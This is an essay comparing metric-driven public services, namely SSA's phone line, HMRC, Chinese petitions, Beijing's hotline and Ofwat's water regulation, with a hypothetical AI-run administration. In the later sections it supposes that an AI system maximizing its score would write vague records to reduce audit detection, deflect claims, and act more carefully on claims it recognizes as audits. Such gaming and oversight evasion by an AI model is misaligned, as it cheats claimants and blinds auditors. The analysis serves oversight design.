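Neither number is quite fair. Waiting for a callback is less of a burden than listening to hold music, because the caller can cook dinner in the meantime. It isn't free either, particularly for someone who can't take a personal call at work. The right average depends on how much a minute of callback time should count against a minute on hold:

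| Weight on a minute of callback time | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Zero, as SSA counts it | 17 minutes |
| One tenth | 24 minutes |
| One quarter | 36 minutes |
| One half | 56 minutes |
| Equal to a minute on hold | 95 minutes |

Even at a weight of one tenth, the average is well above the published one. The bigger problem with a weight of zero is that SSA can improve its score without answering anyone sooner. Suppose 100 callers each wait an hour on hold. If 70 of them instead accept callbacks that take an hour, the average speed of answer falls from 60 minutes to 18. The callers are somewhat better off, but they speak to an employee no earlier.

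SSA began publishing callback waits and queue times in March 2025. In July, the month the senator formally requested the audit, it removed all the figures except the average speed of answer, the total served, the calls handled by automation and the share of calls answered within set times. Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. That worry is reasonable, since someone who reads about a two-hour wait may never claim a benefit she is owed, though she might also use the information to call at a quieter time. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) later called the average speed of answer the "average wait time", although it excludes the wait for a callback, and most of the callers served by employees had waited for one.

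### Callers whom the machine served

Automation accounts for the whole increase in callers served. The automated system handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. If the 68 million callers served in fiscal 2025 were 65 per cent more than the previous year's total, that total was about 41 million. Automation handled 3.6 million of those and employees handled about 37 million. In fiscal 2025 employees handled 33 million, so they seem to have helped around 4 million fewer callers while the total served rose by 27 million. These figures are rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 data, which came from an older phone system. Until April 2025, SSA also counted each automated response instead of each call, so the automated figures for the earlier months are less reliable.

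Whether this matters depends on how many of the 35 million automated calls solved the caller's problem. The system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and a caller who wants to know when her payment will arrive may prefer it to an hour on hold. SSA surveys callers who have spoken to an employee, and 87 per cent of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact. It does not offer this survey to callers who used only the automated system, though they can leave feedback on a website that combines comments about all SSA services.

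The agency therefore knows least about the part of its service that grew most. It may count a person as served if she asks the chatbot why her benefit has stopped, hears a general answer about eligibility and hangs up. The automated system also lost 3.8 million callers between May and September 2025 before they had completed anything.

### Moving staff to the phones

The published average fell from 29.7 minutes in January 2025 to 13.3 in June, even though the number of employees available for the line dropped from about 4,500 to 4,050. Fewer people were calling after a surge early in the year that SSA attributed to a new law affecting 3.2 million beneficiaries. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones each day, and the average fell to 7.5 minutes.

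Actual waits also fell. By September, callers on hold waited 19 minutes, down from an hour and 40 minutes in January, and callbacks took about an hour, down from two and a half. The phone line got much better, even if the published average is misleading.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that SSA moved field-office staff to its national phone line to fix "what had become a public relations crisis". If so, political embarrassment pushed the agency to act within weeks, as losing customers might push a firm. But employees who answer the national line don't do their field-office work that day. According to the Inquirer, the agency scheduled 66 per cent of disability appointments within 28 days in December 2025, down from nearly 90 per cent earlier that year. SSA's managers told the auditors that they had found no major problems in field offices, but the auditors did not check. The agency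 also reports shorter waits for people who visit its offices. SSA may have improved phone service partly by making disability claimants wait longer, but the evidence doesn't settle this.

### Fiscal 2026

SSA's own figures for the following year are much better still. The agency reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, in an October statement published by Newsroom America as *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). It also claimed its highest answer rate in more than a decade and no busy messages in the last six months. An earlier statement, reprinted in the Cibola Citizen, gave an average of 0.6 minutes for July 2026.

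The comparisons do not always use the same baseline. The July statement and the Social Security Administration's (2026) summary of a letter to Congress both start from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024, while the October statement starts from 28. Part of the difference may come from comparing only the same months of each year.

An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that employees were answering almost at once, or that waits were still long but nearly everyone accepted a callback. The system offers callbacks only when it expects a wait of more than five minutes, so in the first case few callers would have received the offer and the zero-wait rule would hardly matter. The high answer rate favours the first explanation. The lack of busy messages is weaker evidence, because callers who would once have heard one may now wait in a queue instead. Some queues in the new phone system can hold up to 40,000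 calls, whereas the old system held about 12,000 in total.

Outsiders disagree about how much of the agency's claimed improvement to believe. In April 2026, an investigation by Democratic senators found waits more than ten times as long as the agency claimed (Sainato, 2026, *Democrats say cuts to social security have caused ‘customer service chaos’*). Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, told The Daily Upside that such an improvement "strains credulity" after the staff cuts, though she hoped she was wrong (*Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*). Other observers thought service had improved at least a little. Congress learned little more when it questioned Bisignano in June. *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony* (Wagner, 2026) describes him frequently trying to shout over Democratic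 lawmakers.

The Social Security Administration's full-time permanent staff fell by 15 per cent, from 56,645 to 48,430, according to a table the agency sent to the Senate with figures to April 2026. The inspector general published the next annual review of the agency's main challenges on 6 November 2026. Foster reports in *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, an article produced with AI assistance, that the agency told the auditors it had moved nearly 2,600 employees to support its phone line in fiscal 2026. The state offices that decide disability claims lost more than a tenth of their examiners.

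Foster's account of the review includes no new count of failed calls and no average wait for 2026. It repeats the figure of 25 million failed calls from fiscal 2025. The auditors had still not examined field-office workloads, so independent evidence about the agency's best year on record is thin.

### What happened to the auditors' draft

An inspector general is supposed to be able to check an agency's figures. In March 2026, the Washington Post reported that a draft of the December audit had included another measure, the "total wait time" to reach an employee, which averaged from 46 minutes to more than two hours in 2025. The measure disappeared after SSA reviewed the draft, according to the Post, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Now We Know Why Trump Fired the Inspector General at Social Security*. The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* adds that the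 Post found the change in the file's version history.

Both outlets are hostile to the administration, and their headlines overstate what the deletion proves. Auditors normally let an agency comment on a draft, and sometimes they drop a measure that the agency has shown is flawed. But the published audit has enough data to approximate the missing measure. If the yearly mix of callbacks and held calls applied in every month, the combined wait was about 50 minutes in September and two hours and 17 minutes in January, which is close to the range in the draft.

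The deletion therefore removed a summary and left the data. The agency could still quote the finding that its metrics were accurate, but its critics had to combine the separate figures for held calls and callbacks to show that a typical wait was several times longer. The Trump administration had already fired the agency's inspector general, and an acting official signed the audit. The commissioner had agreed to let her answer the question it addressed. It is less clear that an inspector in her position could have insisted on a question he opposed.

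### Britain's tax helplines

The main telephone measure at HMRC, the British tax authority, is the share of callers trying to reach an adviser who get through. This measure is harder to inflate, because a caller who gives up in the queue lowers it. In 2023–24 HMRC answered 66.4 per cent of these attempts, against a target of 85 per cent. The phone system cut off about 44,000 callers after they had been on hold for 70 minutes.

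The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend money, published these figures in January 2025 and concluded that HMRC seemed to be running a deliberately poor phone service to push taxpayers online. HMRC called the claim baseless and pointed out that waits had fallen since the previous spring.

The committee had reason to be suspicious. HMRC had planned to cut phone calls and post by 30 per cent between 2021–22 and 2024–25, and it had closed its self-assessment helpline for the summer of 2023 to see whether callers would use online services instead. In March 2024 it announced that the line would close for half of every year, but withdrew the plan a day later after protests from MPs, accountants and charities.

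The committee and HMRC disagreed about motive, and none of this proves that HMRC wanted calls to fail. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, gave a less sinister explanation in 2024. HMRC had to save money, so it cut advisers, expecting digital services to reduce demand. People kept calling, often to chase delays or errors that HMRC had caused. A department in that position gets long queues whether or not anyone intends them, and the intent makes little difference to a taxpayer who has been on hold for 70 minutes.

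HMRC's incentives are also more complicated than a firm's. The Treasury loses money when a confused taxpayer gives up and pays too little, but when a taxpayer gives up on a refund, it keeps the money without risking future business. A department concerned only with revenue would have more reason to help people who underpay than people owed refunds, even though those owed refunds have the stronger grievance.

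Public attention did have an effect. The protests saved the helpline within a day, and in May 2024 the government gave HMRC an extra £51 million to improve its phone service. The 66.4 per cent figure made it easy to argue for the money because anybody could compare it with the target. SSA's published average did not reveal its equivalent figure for fiscal 2025, the 58 per cent calculated above, which was lower than HMRC's, although the two agencies define their calls differently.

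HMRC's answer rate may leave out callers who hang up during the recorded messages, before asking for an adviser. HMRC aims to have 90 per cent of its interactions take place digitally by 2029–30. It could reach that goal by improving its website so that fewer people need to call, or by making it so hard to get through that people give up. Only checking whether those people's tax was right would show which had happened.

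### Petition counts in China

Chinese citizens with a grievance against a local official can petition a higher level of government, in writing or in person. If the local office ignores them, they can go to the provincial capital and then to Beijing. The central government wants these complaints because they reveal local abuses that the officials responsible would rather hide.

For years it also used them to grade those officials. Higher authorities counted how many petitioners travelled from each area, and a high count could keep an official from being promoted. This was presumably meant to make officials solve problems before people felt the need to travel. But an official could also lower the count by stopping the travellers, which was often cheaper. Sending two men to stop a petitioner at a Beijing railway station costs a few train tickets, while resolving a dispute over seized land might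 mean compensating an entire village.

Local governments in China had petitioners detained on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009) documents a network of unofficial "black jails" in Beijing, often in hostels, whose operators held petitioners without legal process until officials took them home. Local governments paid the operators a daily fee for each person. The legal scholar Carl Minzner argued in *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009) that the way officials were graded encouraged the repression, since it punished them for unrest that their superiors noticed.

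This is the closest real case to the AI government that critics fear, although it involved no software. The central government rewarded low complaint counts, and its agents found it easier to suppress complaints than to resolve them, so the counts became less informative. The central authorities recognized at least part of the problem and stopped ranking provinces by petition numbers in 2013, but local officials still had reasons to keep petitioners away from the capital.

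### When a complaint gets an answer

Petitioners in China cannot vote out a county government, and few can threaten to leave. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested whether anything else makes officials respond. They sent online requests to 2,103 county governments, each asking for help in obtaining a minimum-income benefit. The requests differed only in a randomly assigned addition. Some included a warning that people in the same situation might act together, some included a warning that the writer would report the county to higher authorities, and some included a statement of long-standing loyalty to the Communist Party. The control requests had no addition.

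About a third of the counties responded. Threatening collective action or threatening to report officials raised the response rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, while party loyalty made no clear difference. Unlike the threat to report them, the threat of collective action also made officials more likely to answer in public, where other residents could see the reply.

These results count against the view that complaints have force only when the complainant could leave. Nobody in the experiment threatened to move, but the response rate rose when the request came with a threat of trouble from a crowd or a superior. Even then, most counties ignored it. The researchers also measured replies rather than benefits paid, so a polite answer explaining where to apply counted as a response.

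A threat to complain to an official's superiors is weaker when the complaint may not reach them. For *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and the senior officials for whom it summarized citizens' online complaints. They compared the complaints with the summaries and found that the agency systematically concealed complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them through patronage.

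It usually left the wrongdoing out of its summaries, and rarely lied or deleted the post. A post accusing an official of taking bribes over a demolished house could reach his superiors as a problem with housing compensation. Anyone online could have read the original, but a senior official responsible for millions of people relies on summaries. Such omissions would be hard to detect by counting complaints, because the complaint is still included.

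### Beijing's 12345 hotline

In 2019 Beijing began grading its local offices in a way that avoids the worst incentive created by petition counts. Residents call the 12345 hotline about anything from a broken lift to unpaid wages. Hotline staff pass each case to the subdistrict, township or department responsible, and later call the resident back to ask whether the office got in touch, whether it solved the problem and how satisfied the resident was. Each month the city ranks more than 300 subdistricts and townships by their rates of response, resolution and satisfaction, and its leaders question those at the bottom.

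Under the three rates, an official does best when people who complain report that he solved their problem, whereas under the petition system he did best when nobody complained. His own office doesn't collect the answers. According to the city government, the resolution rate rose from 53 per cent in 2019 to more than 90 per cent within a few years, and satisfaction rose from 65 per cent to a similar level.

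Many residents presumably got their lifts mended. But officials' careers depend on these rates, so the rates are poor evidence of how much service improved. Officials can raise them by fixing the lift, but also by visiting the caller to plead for a good rating, or by arguing that a demand was unreasonable and shouldn't count. They may put a persistent caller's parking dispute ahead of a more serious problem whose victim hasn't called. Beijing has since added AI tools that help operators record cases and route them to the right office. These should reduce routing errors, but they don't change what an official gains from a good rating.

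Better evidence that grading changes results comes from China's rivers, where researchers could measure the outcome independently of the grade. Higher authorities judge local officials partly on water quality readings from monitoring stations. A station detects pollution only from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang, 2020) therefore compares factories just upstream of a station with factories just downstream. The upstream factories emitted over 57 per cent less of a standard class of water pollutant.

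Grading had a strong effect upstream of the station, where results counted toward the grade, but people living a short way downstream benefited much less. The hotline does not record grievances that never become calls, just as the station does not record pollution from factories downstream.

Complaints are also more effective when other people can see them. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a national experiment in China in which volunteers reported firms that had broken pollution limits. Appeals to the regulator on social media substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private appeals about the same kind of violation had a smaller effect. Adding "likes" and "shares" to a public appeal made the regulator work harder. An agency that moves complaints from a public forum to a private chat may therefore weaken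 them, even if it reads every one.

### Who could see neglect and who could punish it

The penalty term in the break-even condition requires somebody who knows about a bad decision to deflect a complaint and somebody who can make the agency regret it. In these cases they were often not the same people:

| Case | Who could see grievances missing from the main measure | Who could punish neglect |
|---|---|---|
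| Social Security | The inspector general, through call records, and a senator's staff, by ringing the line | The president and Congress |
| HMRC | The National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee | Ministers and Parliament |
| Chinese petitions | Local officials, and the petitioners they stopped | Higher officials, who relied on reports from below |
| Beijing's hotline | Residents who hadn't called, and sometimes their local office | City leaders |

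MPs overseeing HMRC came closest to being able to both expose failures and punish them, because they could read an unflattering number and also vote on the department's money. Senator Warren could expose Social Security's waiting times, but she was in the minority party and could not discipline its commissioner. Chinese superiors had far more power over their subordinates than Warren or the MPs had over an agency, since they could end an official's career. That power made officials try harder both to serve residents and to hide their failures. Which they did more depended on whether it was easier to serve residents or to hide failures without their superiors noticing.

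None of these systems would reliably have found people who had valid claims but never contacted anyone, because call records and petition counts cover only those who called or petitioned. To find the others, someone would have to check a random sample of the agency's decisions for errors, including decisions nobody had complained about.

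## AI rule compared with a regulated utility

The regulated utility is probably the most hopeful model for metric-driven AI rule. A household in Leeds with a wrong water bill can't switch suppliers, because one company runs the pipes for the whole area. The household is about as captive as someone whose benefit payments have stopped, but governments have spent decades working out how to make such companies treat captive customers decently.

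### The parts of a regulated utility

A regulated utility has a monopoly in its territory, since a second network of pipes or wires would waste money. In return, it must serve every household there, including a remote farm that costs more to supply than it pays. An outside regulator limits its prices, sets service standards with penalties for missing them, and can inspect its data. A court or similar body hears appeals.

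*Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by the MPs on the EFRA Committee, who oversee environmental policy, describes England's water industry as fully privatised but highly regulated. The economic regulator, Ofwat, also covers Wales. According to the *PR24 Final determinations summary* from the CMA, Britain's competition authority, Ofwat decides how much each company needs to spend and how much its investors may earn, which determines what the company can collect from bills. A company that disagrees can ask the CMA for a new decision. Five of the 16 companies rejected Ofwat's decisions in the 2024 price review.

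Customers have a narrower right of appeal than water companies, which can contest a decision about their entire revenue. After a supply interruption, South East Water told one household that it owed them no compensation but credited the account with £75 as a gesture of goodwill. The customer believed that the company's own code of practice entitled him to another £175. According to Ofwat's *Final decision* (2024), the regulator told him that it could rule only on payments under the national regulations, so he couldn't get it to enforce the company's code.

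Brown and Sappington (2023) explain that intense competition can force suppliers to offer good service at prices close to cost. When a company's customers can't leave, regulators have to create that pressure.

### Why a price cap alone invites worse service

Under the older method of regulation, prices follow costs, so a company has little reason to save money. A price cap fixes charges for several years and lets the company keep what it saves in the meantime. This encourages efficiency, but answering complaints also costs money. The company's profit is

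*PN − C(s)*

where *P* is the capped price, *N* is the number of households, *s* is the quality of service and *C(s)* is the cost of providing it. If a shop lets *s* fall, some customers leave and *N* falls too. A water company's *N* stays the same, so it earns most by offering the worst service it can get away with.

A regulator can change this by paying the company an amount *b* for each unit of quality, which makes the profit

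*PN + bs − C(s)*

The company then improves its service until the next unit would cost more than *b*. For example, a company might have three batches of unresolved complaints, which would cost £200,000, £350,000 and £600,000 to resolve. Customers value resolving each batch at £400,000. Under a price cap alone, the company resolves none of them. If the regulator pays £400,000 per batch resolved, the company resolves the first two and leaves the third, which would cost more to resolve than customers think it is worth. A £400,000 penalty for each unresolved batch would lead to the same choices but lower profits.

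Sappington's *Regulating Service Quality* (2005) surveys the economic research on designing such incentives for electricity, telephone and water companies. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service*, an online reference for regulators, lists minimum standards, rewards and penalties as the main options, and says regulators also need a way to monitor quality. The payment *b* has no effect if the regulator can't tell resolved complaints from abandoned ones.

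In *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (2010), Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka tested the theory on power cuts, using data on 78 American utilities from 1993 to 1999. Under incentive regulation, which rewards cost savings as a price cap does, power cuts lasted significantly longer but were not necessarily more frequent. Explicit quality standards offset the increase in duration. Incentive regulation plausibly affected duration more than frequency because the frequency of power cuts depends heavily on equipment installed years earlier, whereas their duration depends on how many repair crews are on duty. A company can reduce its repair crews within months, and it can cut complaint staff just as easily.

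*Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) found that incentive regulation of American telephone companies between 1991 and 2002 was associated with faster installation, fewer fault reports and higher customer satisfaction. But the companies also met fewer of their installation commitments and took longer to fix reported problems. A regulator who looked only at satisfaction would have missed the slower repairs. An earlier review, *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003), also found mixed results. Price caps put the most pressure on the parts of service that regulators don't reward, but they don't ruin service everywhere.

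### From counting complaints to surveying customers

Ofwat first tried to reward complaint handling directly through the Service Incentive Mechanism, which ran from 2010 to 2020. Initially, half of a company's score came from a survey of customers who had contacted it, and half came from counts of complaints and "unwanted contacts", meaning calls that customers would rather not have had to make, such as one to chase a missing refund. Complaints counted for more as they escalated. In 2015 Ofwat raised the survey's share to three-quarters.

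The mechanism discouraged crude deflection because the company lost more points when a customer came back angrier. It gave less protection to customers who gave up after the first call. The company's staff also decided which calls to record as unwanted, so defining ordinary enquiries broadly could improve the score.

Its successor, the customer measure of experience (C-MeX), relies on surveys. Ofwat ranked the companies without paying them in the trial year, 2019–20, and payments began the following year. BMG, an outside research firm, runs two surveys. One samples people who recently contacted their company, for example about a bill or a service failure, according to South East Water's performance page. The other samples the company's household customers more widely, so it can reach someone who tried to complain and gave up. Neither survey would identify a household that has overpaid for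 years without noticing.

Water companies that do well compared with the others can collect more from their customers, and those that do badly must return money through lower bills, according to Ofwat's *Consultation measures of experience at PR24* (2023). In Ofwat's published ranking for 2021–22, Wessex Water came first with 84.82 points out of 100 and earned £1.786 million. Northumbrian Water came second with 84.46 but earned £2.877 million, because payments are based on revenue and it is a bigger company.

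Scores have since fallen. The average was 73.99 in 2024–25, when Northumbrian Water led with 80.36 and Thames Water came last with 61.44, according to Water Industry Journal's *Ofwat and BMG report reveals key insights into customer satisfaction*. Northumbrian reports that it came first again in 2025–26 with 75.17, but a new survey began with the 2025–30 price period, so the two years' scores may not be comparable.

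Ranking companies against each other protects them from blame for events that affect them all, such as a drought or a national rise in bills. It also lets a company earn a reward for getting worse more slowly than the others. If every company's score fell by ten points, the ranking would stay the same. Ofwat's *Water Company Performance Report 2024-25* describes customer satisfaction as the lowest since the measure began, a decline that a ranking alone would not show.

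These payments also don't specifically compensate the customers a company has failed. Ofwat returned more than £700 million to customers over five years for missed targets of all kinds, according to its summary of the period. That is less than £30 for each of about 25 million households, and a customer whose complaint the company ignored gets the same discount as a satisfied neighbour. The separate Guaranteed Standards Scheme does require a company that misses certain standards to pay the affected customer a fixed amount. But CCW, the watchdog for water customers, points out in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-2025* that the scheme had changed little in 35 years and no longer reflected the impact of poor service.

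### What a resolved complaint earns

C-MeX can make redress profitable even though the customer can't leave. Water Industry Journal reports that customers who felt their company had resolved their issue gave an average satisfaction score of 84.8, compared with 46.5 for those who did not.

A hypothetical company handles 200,000 contacts a year and gains £500,000 for each additional C-MeX point. If it resolves another 2,000 contacts, or 1 per cent, its average score in the survey of recent contacts rises by about 0.38 points. If that survey makes up half of C-MeX, the overall score rises by 0.19 points, which earns the company about £96,000, or £48 per additional contact resolved.

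The company therefore gains by settling a complaint that costs less than £48 and loses by settling one that costs £200. Both customers fill in the same ten-point scale, so the larger grievance doesn't count for more. An AI administration scored on satisfaction would have the same reason to resolve many small grievances before a single large one. The £48 figure is probably too high, because companies may resolve the easy problems most often, and the customers who had them may have been less annoyed to begin with.

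### False figures

In the 2020–25 price period, water companies reported much of the data that determined their rewards and penalties. Ofwat's *Consolidated PR19 final determinations* (2023) made each company responsible for reporting accurate and complete information, although several had already abused self-reporting.

In 2007 and 2008, Ofwat announced that it was fining Southern Water £20.3 million and Severn Trent £35.8 million for deliberately misreporting customer-service data and for poor service. Nearly all of Severn Trent's fine was for the false data. Ofwat used measures of service when it set prices, so a company that appeared to serve its customers well could charge them more.

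In 2019 Southern Water agreed to a package worth £126 million, mostly rebates to customers, after Ofwat found that it had again concealed poor performance, this time at its sewage treatment works. At some works, staff had made sure that no wastewater was flowing out when a sample was due, so there was nothing to test. The results from the remaining samples could be accurate and still give a false picture of how the works performed.

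More recently, Ofwat's *Corporate releases* list a £40 million payment by Welsh Water, which followed an investigation into misreported leakage and water consumption. Leakage is hard to measure, so even an honest company can report a wrong figure. But a wrong figure that makes a company look good is unlikely to come to light unless someone outside the company checks it. Ofwat's rules for 2025–30 require rigorous assurance of company data and allow the regulator to step in if the data is poor.

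C-MeX is harder to falsify because BMG collects the answers. Companies can still influence which customers are unhappy enough to give a low score, for instance by treating people well in the week after they call, which at least gives those customers some good treatment.

### Detection and the break-even condition

With captive customers, *p* is 0, so deflection saves the company money whenever the cost of redress, *r*, is more than the expected penalty, *qF*. If redress costs $40 and the penalty is $500, a 10 per cent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $50, so redress is cheaper. At 2 per cent, the expected penalty is $10 and the company gains $30 by deflecting. The two options cost the same at 8 per cent.

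The chance of detection, *q*, depends on whether someone examines the case and whether the file reveals what went wrong. If an auditor examines 12 per cent of closed cases and the files reveal 90 per cent of the errors, *q* is 10.8 per cent and redress pays. If the supplier keeps the files and words them so that they reveal only 15 per cent of the errors, *q* falls to 1.8 per cent at the same audit rate. Giving the auditor more staff would help only a little, because *q* would be only 7.5 per cent even if the auditor examined half of all closed cases.

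Larger fines can make up for a low *q*, but Ofwat may not want to bankrupt a company that supplies millions of homes, and fines leave less money for repairs. It is usually better to have data that the supplier doesn't control, such as a survey run by someone else or a meter that the customer can read. Such data is the main requirement of the utility model, and metric-driven AI rule could easily lack it because the system that decides a claim would often also record the decision.

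### The regulator under reform

Ofwat is to be replaced because of public anger about sewage and bills. Sir Jon Cunliffe's Independent Water Commission, which the government set up in 2024, recommended in July 2025 that a single new regulator take over from Ofwat and combine its work with environmental and drinking-water regulation. The government accepted this in January 2026. Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms* explains that a dedicated team would supervise each company and intervene earlier when the company performs badly. The regulator would also have a chief engineer and bring back hands-on checks, so that companies "are not marking their own homework" (The Independent, *Water companies face biggest overhaul in a generation as new regulator unveiled*, 2026).

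Customers would get an ombudsman. In November 2026 the government also announced plans to turn CCW into a Water Watchdog with powers to demand action from both the companies and the regulator. *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds*, from the environment department (Defra), mentions automatic fines and criminal liability for water bosses who hide sewage spills. In *Regional water councils*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Hardy (2026) describes eight councils that will bring together local leaders, businesses and community representatives to set regional priorities. The councils would give people more say over reservoirs and sewers, but they aren't designed to fix individual bills.

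Most of this depends on a Water Bill. The government still hadn't brought it forward on 2 December 2026, according to *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, a statement by the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party. The Independent expected Ofwat to survive until at least 2027.

The EFRA Committee supports the new regulator only tentatively. It worries about regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Staff who work closely with one company will understand it better than Ofwat did, but may also come to sympathize with it or hope for a job there. The committee wants strict recruitment rules, audits of the regulator and better verification of the companies' data.

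Households sent the water watchdog 84 per cent more complaints than a year earlier and sent the companies 56 per cent more, according to LBC's *Complaints to watchdog about water firms hit highest increase in 20 years*. Steep rises in bills were the main cause, so the increase doesn't prove that companies were handling complaints worse. The industry's trade body responded that companies dealt with 94 per cent of complaints at the earliest stage, without further involvement from the watchdog, but that figure could include customers who gave up after the first reply. The watchdog's rating of how much effort customers need to get a complaint resolved is more useful for spotting deflection.

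### AI rule, part by part

An AI administration would resemble a water company closely in some respects and poorly in others.

| Part | Water company in England | AI administration |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive territory | One company runs the network in each area | Complete, since only the state can grant a benefit or permit |
| Duty to serve | Law and licence require it | Present if the law gives people entitlements that the system can't change |
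| Price control | Ofwat limits bills | Legislators set taxes and budgets |
| Standards with penalties | C-MeX and guaranteed payments | Possible, but a fine on an agency is public money |
| Outside regulator with data | Ofwat, partly dependent on company figures | An auditor, if the system can't alter the records |
| Appeal | To the CMA for companies, narrower for customers | To a court, if the system issues a decision that someone can challenge |

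A fixed budget affects an agency much as a price cap affects a company. The agency's claimants can't leave, and when its staff correct mistakes, they have less time for other work. HMRC cut its telephone advisers to save money before demand for them had fallen. An AI system with a cost target but no target for correct decisions would face the same pressure.

Penalties affect a water company and a benefits agency differently. When Ofwat reduces what a water company can collect, shareholders lose money and have reason to replace the managers. A fine on a benefits agency moves money from one public account to another and may leave less for claimants. But designers can penalize an AI system without a fine by subtracting 500 points from its score for each wrongly closed claim that an auditor finds, with each point worth the same as a dollar saved.

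Penalties may work better on software than on people, since a manager can ignore a penalty that falls on another department's budget. An AI system that maximizes its score would account for the penalty in every case, but it would also account for *q*, the chance of detection. If vaguer records cut *q* from 10 to 2 per cent, the expected penalty on each bad decision would fall from 50 points to 10. Unless the auditor also penalized vague records, the system would then write them and deflect claims to raise its score, without being told to deceive anyone.

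### The case for the likeness

The comparison is strongest for an AI system with a limited job. One example would be a system that decides disability claims under a law it can't amend. Elected ministers would set its targets and could lose office over them. An auditor who reports to parliament would re-examine a random sample of claims every month, including claims nobody complained about. Any claimant could take a refusal to a court, which could order back payment and require the agency to correct similar cases.

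This agency has nearly everything a regulated utility has, and its regulator may have better tools. An auditor could submit thousands of invented claims with known correct answers and count how often the system gets them wrong. The 2026 study of lying service agents used this method on 18 language models. Sending thousands of fake customers to human call centres would cost far more and take staff time from real callers. The auditor could also submit the same claim twice with one detail changed, such as the claimant's age or how angrily she writes, to test whether the system treats people better if they seem likely to cause trouble.

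The test claims would have to look real. Southern's staff knew when a sample was due, and an AI system that could recognize an audit might treat audited claims more carefully than others. The auditor would need to mix test claims with ordinary ones and check real decisions as well.

England's special administration regime also suggests a remedy for persistent failure. If a water company fails badly enough, a court can put an administrator in charge while the water supply continues. The EFRA Committee wants this to be a real threat to companies that refuse to change. Ministers could similarly replace a failing AI system, but besides the legal power to do so, they would need a second system or enough trained staff to keep payments going.

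Even if AI rule closely resembles a regulated utility, the comparison suggests only moderate service. Customers' trust in water companies fell to 6.07 out of 10, the lowest in 15 years of surveys, according to CCW's *Trust in water companies hits a new low*. But companies have reduced sewer flooding inside homes and businesses by 43 per cent in recent years, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance*. People who rely on the imagined disability agency would have good reason to expect fewer wrong decisions than if it had no auditor, but they would still sometimes have to fight for what it owed them.

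### A government that regulates itself

One objection to the comparison is that Ofwat can discipline Thames Water because Thames Water doesn't control Ofwat. A company can't dismiss its regulator, change the law on data or choose the judges who hear its appeal. A government that runs the AI system may be able to do all three. If it does, the agency still has an exclusive territory and captive customers, but it no longer has the independent oversight that a regulated utility has.

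The government plans to repeal the limits, each below 3 per cent, on its shareholdings in the major English water companies, according to Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026). It hasn't announced any purchases. If it bought a company, a lower penalty for poor service would save it money, so ministers would have to decide how to reconcile their role as shareholder with independent regulation.

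Evidence suggests that governments do go easier on one another. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how public and private organizations complied with American laws on air pollution and drinking water. Public organizations broke the laws significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized for it. One reason they suggest is that a city may find it easier than a firm to fight a regulation through political channels. An AI-run agency would have the same channels. However, the study covers water systems and power stations, so the size of the difference may not carry over to benefit decisions.

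A state isn't one organization, so a public supplier can have a public regulator, provided that the supplier can't give the regulator orders. Constitutions already divide the work of making laws, administering them and judging disputes, and many countries have an auditor who doesn't work for ministers. Scottish Water is publicly owned and households can't switch to another supplier, but a separate public commission limits its charges and monitors its performance.

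How well this reply works depends on the country. The head of Britain's National Audit Office can be removed only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it. An American president can fire an inspector general, as the Trump administration did at Social Security before the audit of its phone line. Although the United States has separated powers, the independence of that audit depended on the restraint of the government being audited.

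AI could also combine functions that a constitution separates. An agency, its auditor and the courts might all buy software from the same company, or the auditor might rely on the agency's own system to summarize millions of decisions. The auditor could then be legally independent and still miss every error that the summary left out. To prevent this, the agency could send the auditor a copy of each claim and decision as soon as it decides, so that nobody in the agency can edit the copy later. The auditor would also need people or software from elsewhere to read the copies, and a way to ask claimants directly whether the record is true.

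## AI rule compared with a monopoly firm, and what fits neither model

A utility whose regulator has lost its independence is just a monopoly. Economists have modelled monopolists whose customers can refuse to buy, and rulers who take a share of everything their subjects produce. Even if they knew all about every grievance, the monopolist and the ruler would each leave some unresolved, though not the same ones.

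### How a monopolist chooses quality

Before a firm pays to handle complaints better, it has to work out how much more it could then charge. If it wants to keep all its customers, the answer depends on the marginal customer, who finds the product only just worth its price. She stops buying if the price rises by more than the improvement is worth to her. Other customers may value the improvement far more, but the firm can't learn this from prices. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, identifies this missing information as the source of the market failure.

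Let *s* be the quality of service, *x* the number of customers and *P(x, s)* the highest price at which that many people will buy. If costs are *C(x, s)*, the firm's profit is

*xP(x, s) − C(x, s)*

When quality rises slightly and *x* stays the same, the firm can raise its price by *m* = ∂*P*/∂*s*, the amount the marginal customer would pay for the improvement. Let *a* be the average amount customers would pay for it and *k* its cost. The firm makes the improvement if *xm > k*, whereas the firm and its customers together would gain if *xa > k*.

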